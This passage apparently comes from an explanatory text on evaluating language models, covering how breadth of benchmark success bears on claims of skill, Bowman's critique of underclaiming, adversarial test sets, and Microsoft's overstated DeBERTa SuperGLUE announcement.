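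Another reply is that breadth of success is evidence of skill. Suppose a system with the skill has a 0.95 probability of passing any given inference dataset, and one that relies on shortcuts has a 0.5 probability. Passing one dataset multiplies the odds of skill over shortcuts by 1.9. Passing four with unrelated shortcuts multiplies the odds by 1.9⁴, or about 13. If all four share the same shortcut, the figure is only about 1.6, because a system that passes one by using the shortcut will pass them all. Breadth is therefore strong evidence when the datasets have little in common and the model has not trained on them. It supports a claim about the range of tasks tested more than one about language understanding in general.

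Critics can also understate what models can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021), who helped build SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, complains that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. For example, Jia and Liang (2017) added distracting sentences to SQuAD's passages. On the harder of two altered versions, the best system they studied had an F1 score of 39. BERT later scored 64 and XLNet 69. Yet Linzen (2020) cited the experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

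Research analysing pretrained models often lagged behind the newest models. Bowman sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference, and none examined a model newer than summer 2019. Half examined only BERT. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun task, while DeBERTa reached 96%.

Low scores on adversarial test sets need similar care. If the builders keep only items that a particular model gets wrong, that model scores zero by design, however good it is otherwise. Bowman asks anyone reporting a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

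Bowman also warns against treating a claim about meaning as a claim about performance. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, in the sense of how language relates to the world outside it. Even a perfect translation system might work without meaning in this sense. Their argument therefore does not imply that such a model will fail at tasks done entirely in text, although later papers cited it as if it did.

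Bowman's concern is partly practical. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who call the system incapable, and may also ignore their accurate warnings about harm. Bowman's criticism weakens Linzen's evidence that models fail on unfamiliar data. It doesn't weaken the point about efficiency, because T5 improved on BERT after being trained on about 40 times as much text.

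### Rewording a claim

In January 2021 Microsoft announced that "DeBERTa surpassing human performance on SuperGLUE marks an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues cite this as an example of marketing that overstates a benchmark result. The human scores came from small samples, so DeBERTa's half-point lead does not show that it was better than the crowdworkers, who also had far less practice at the tasks. "General AI" has no agreed definition, and eight English tests could not establish it. The results support the narrower claim that, after training on examples of the tasks, DeBERTa scores about as well as crowdworkers on average across SuperGLUE's eight English tests.
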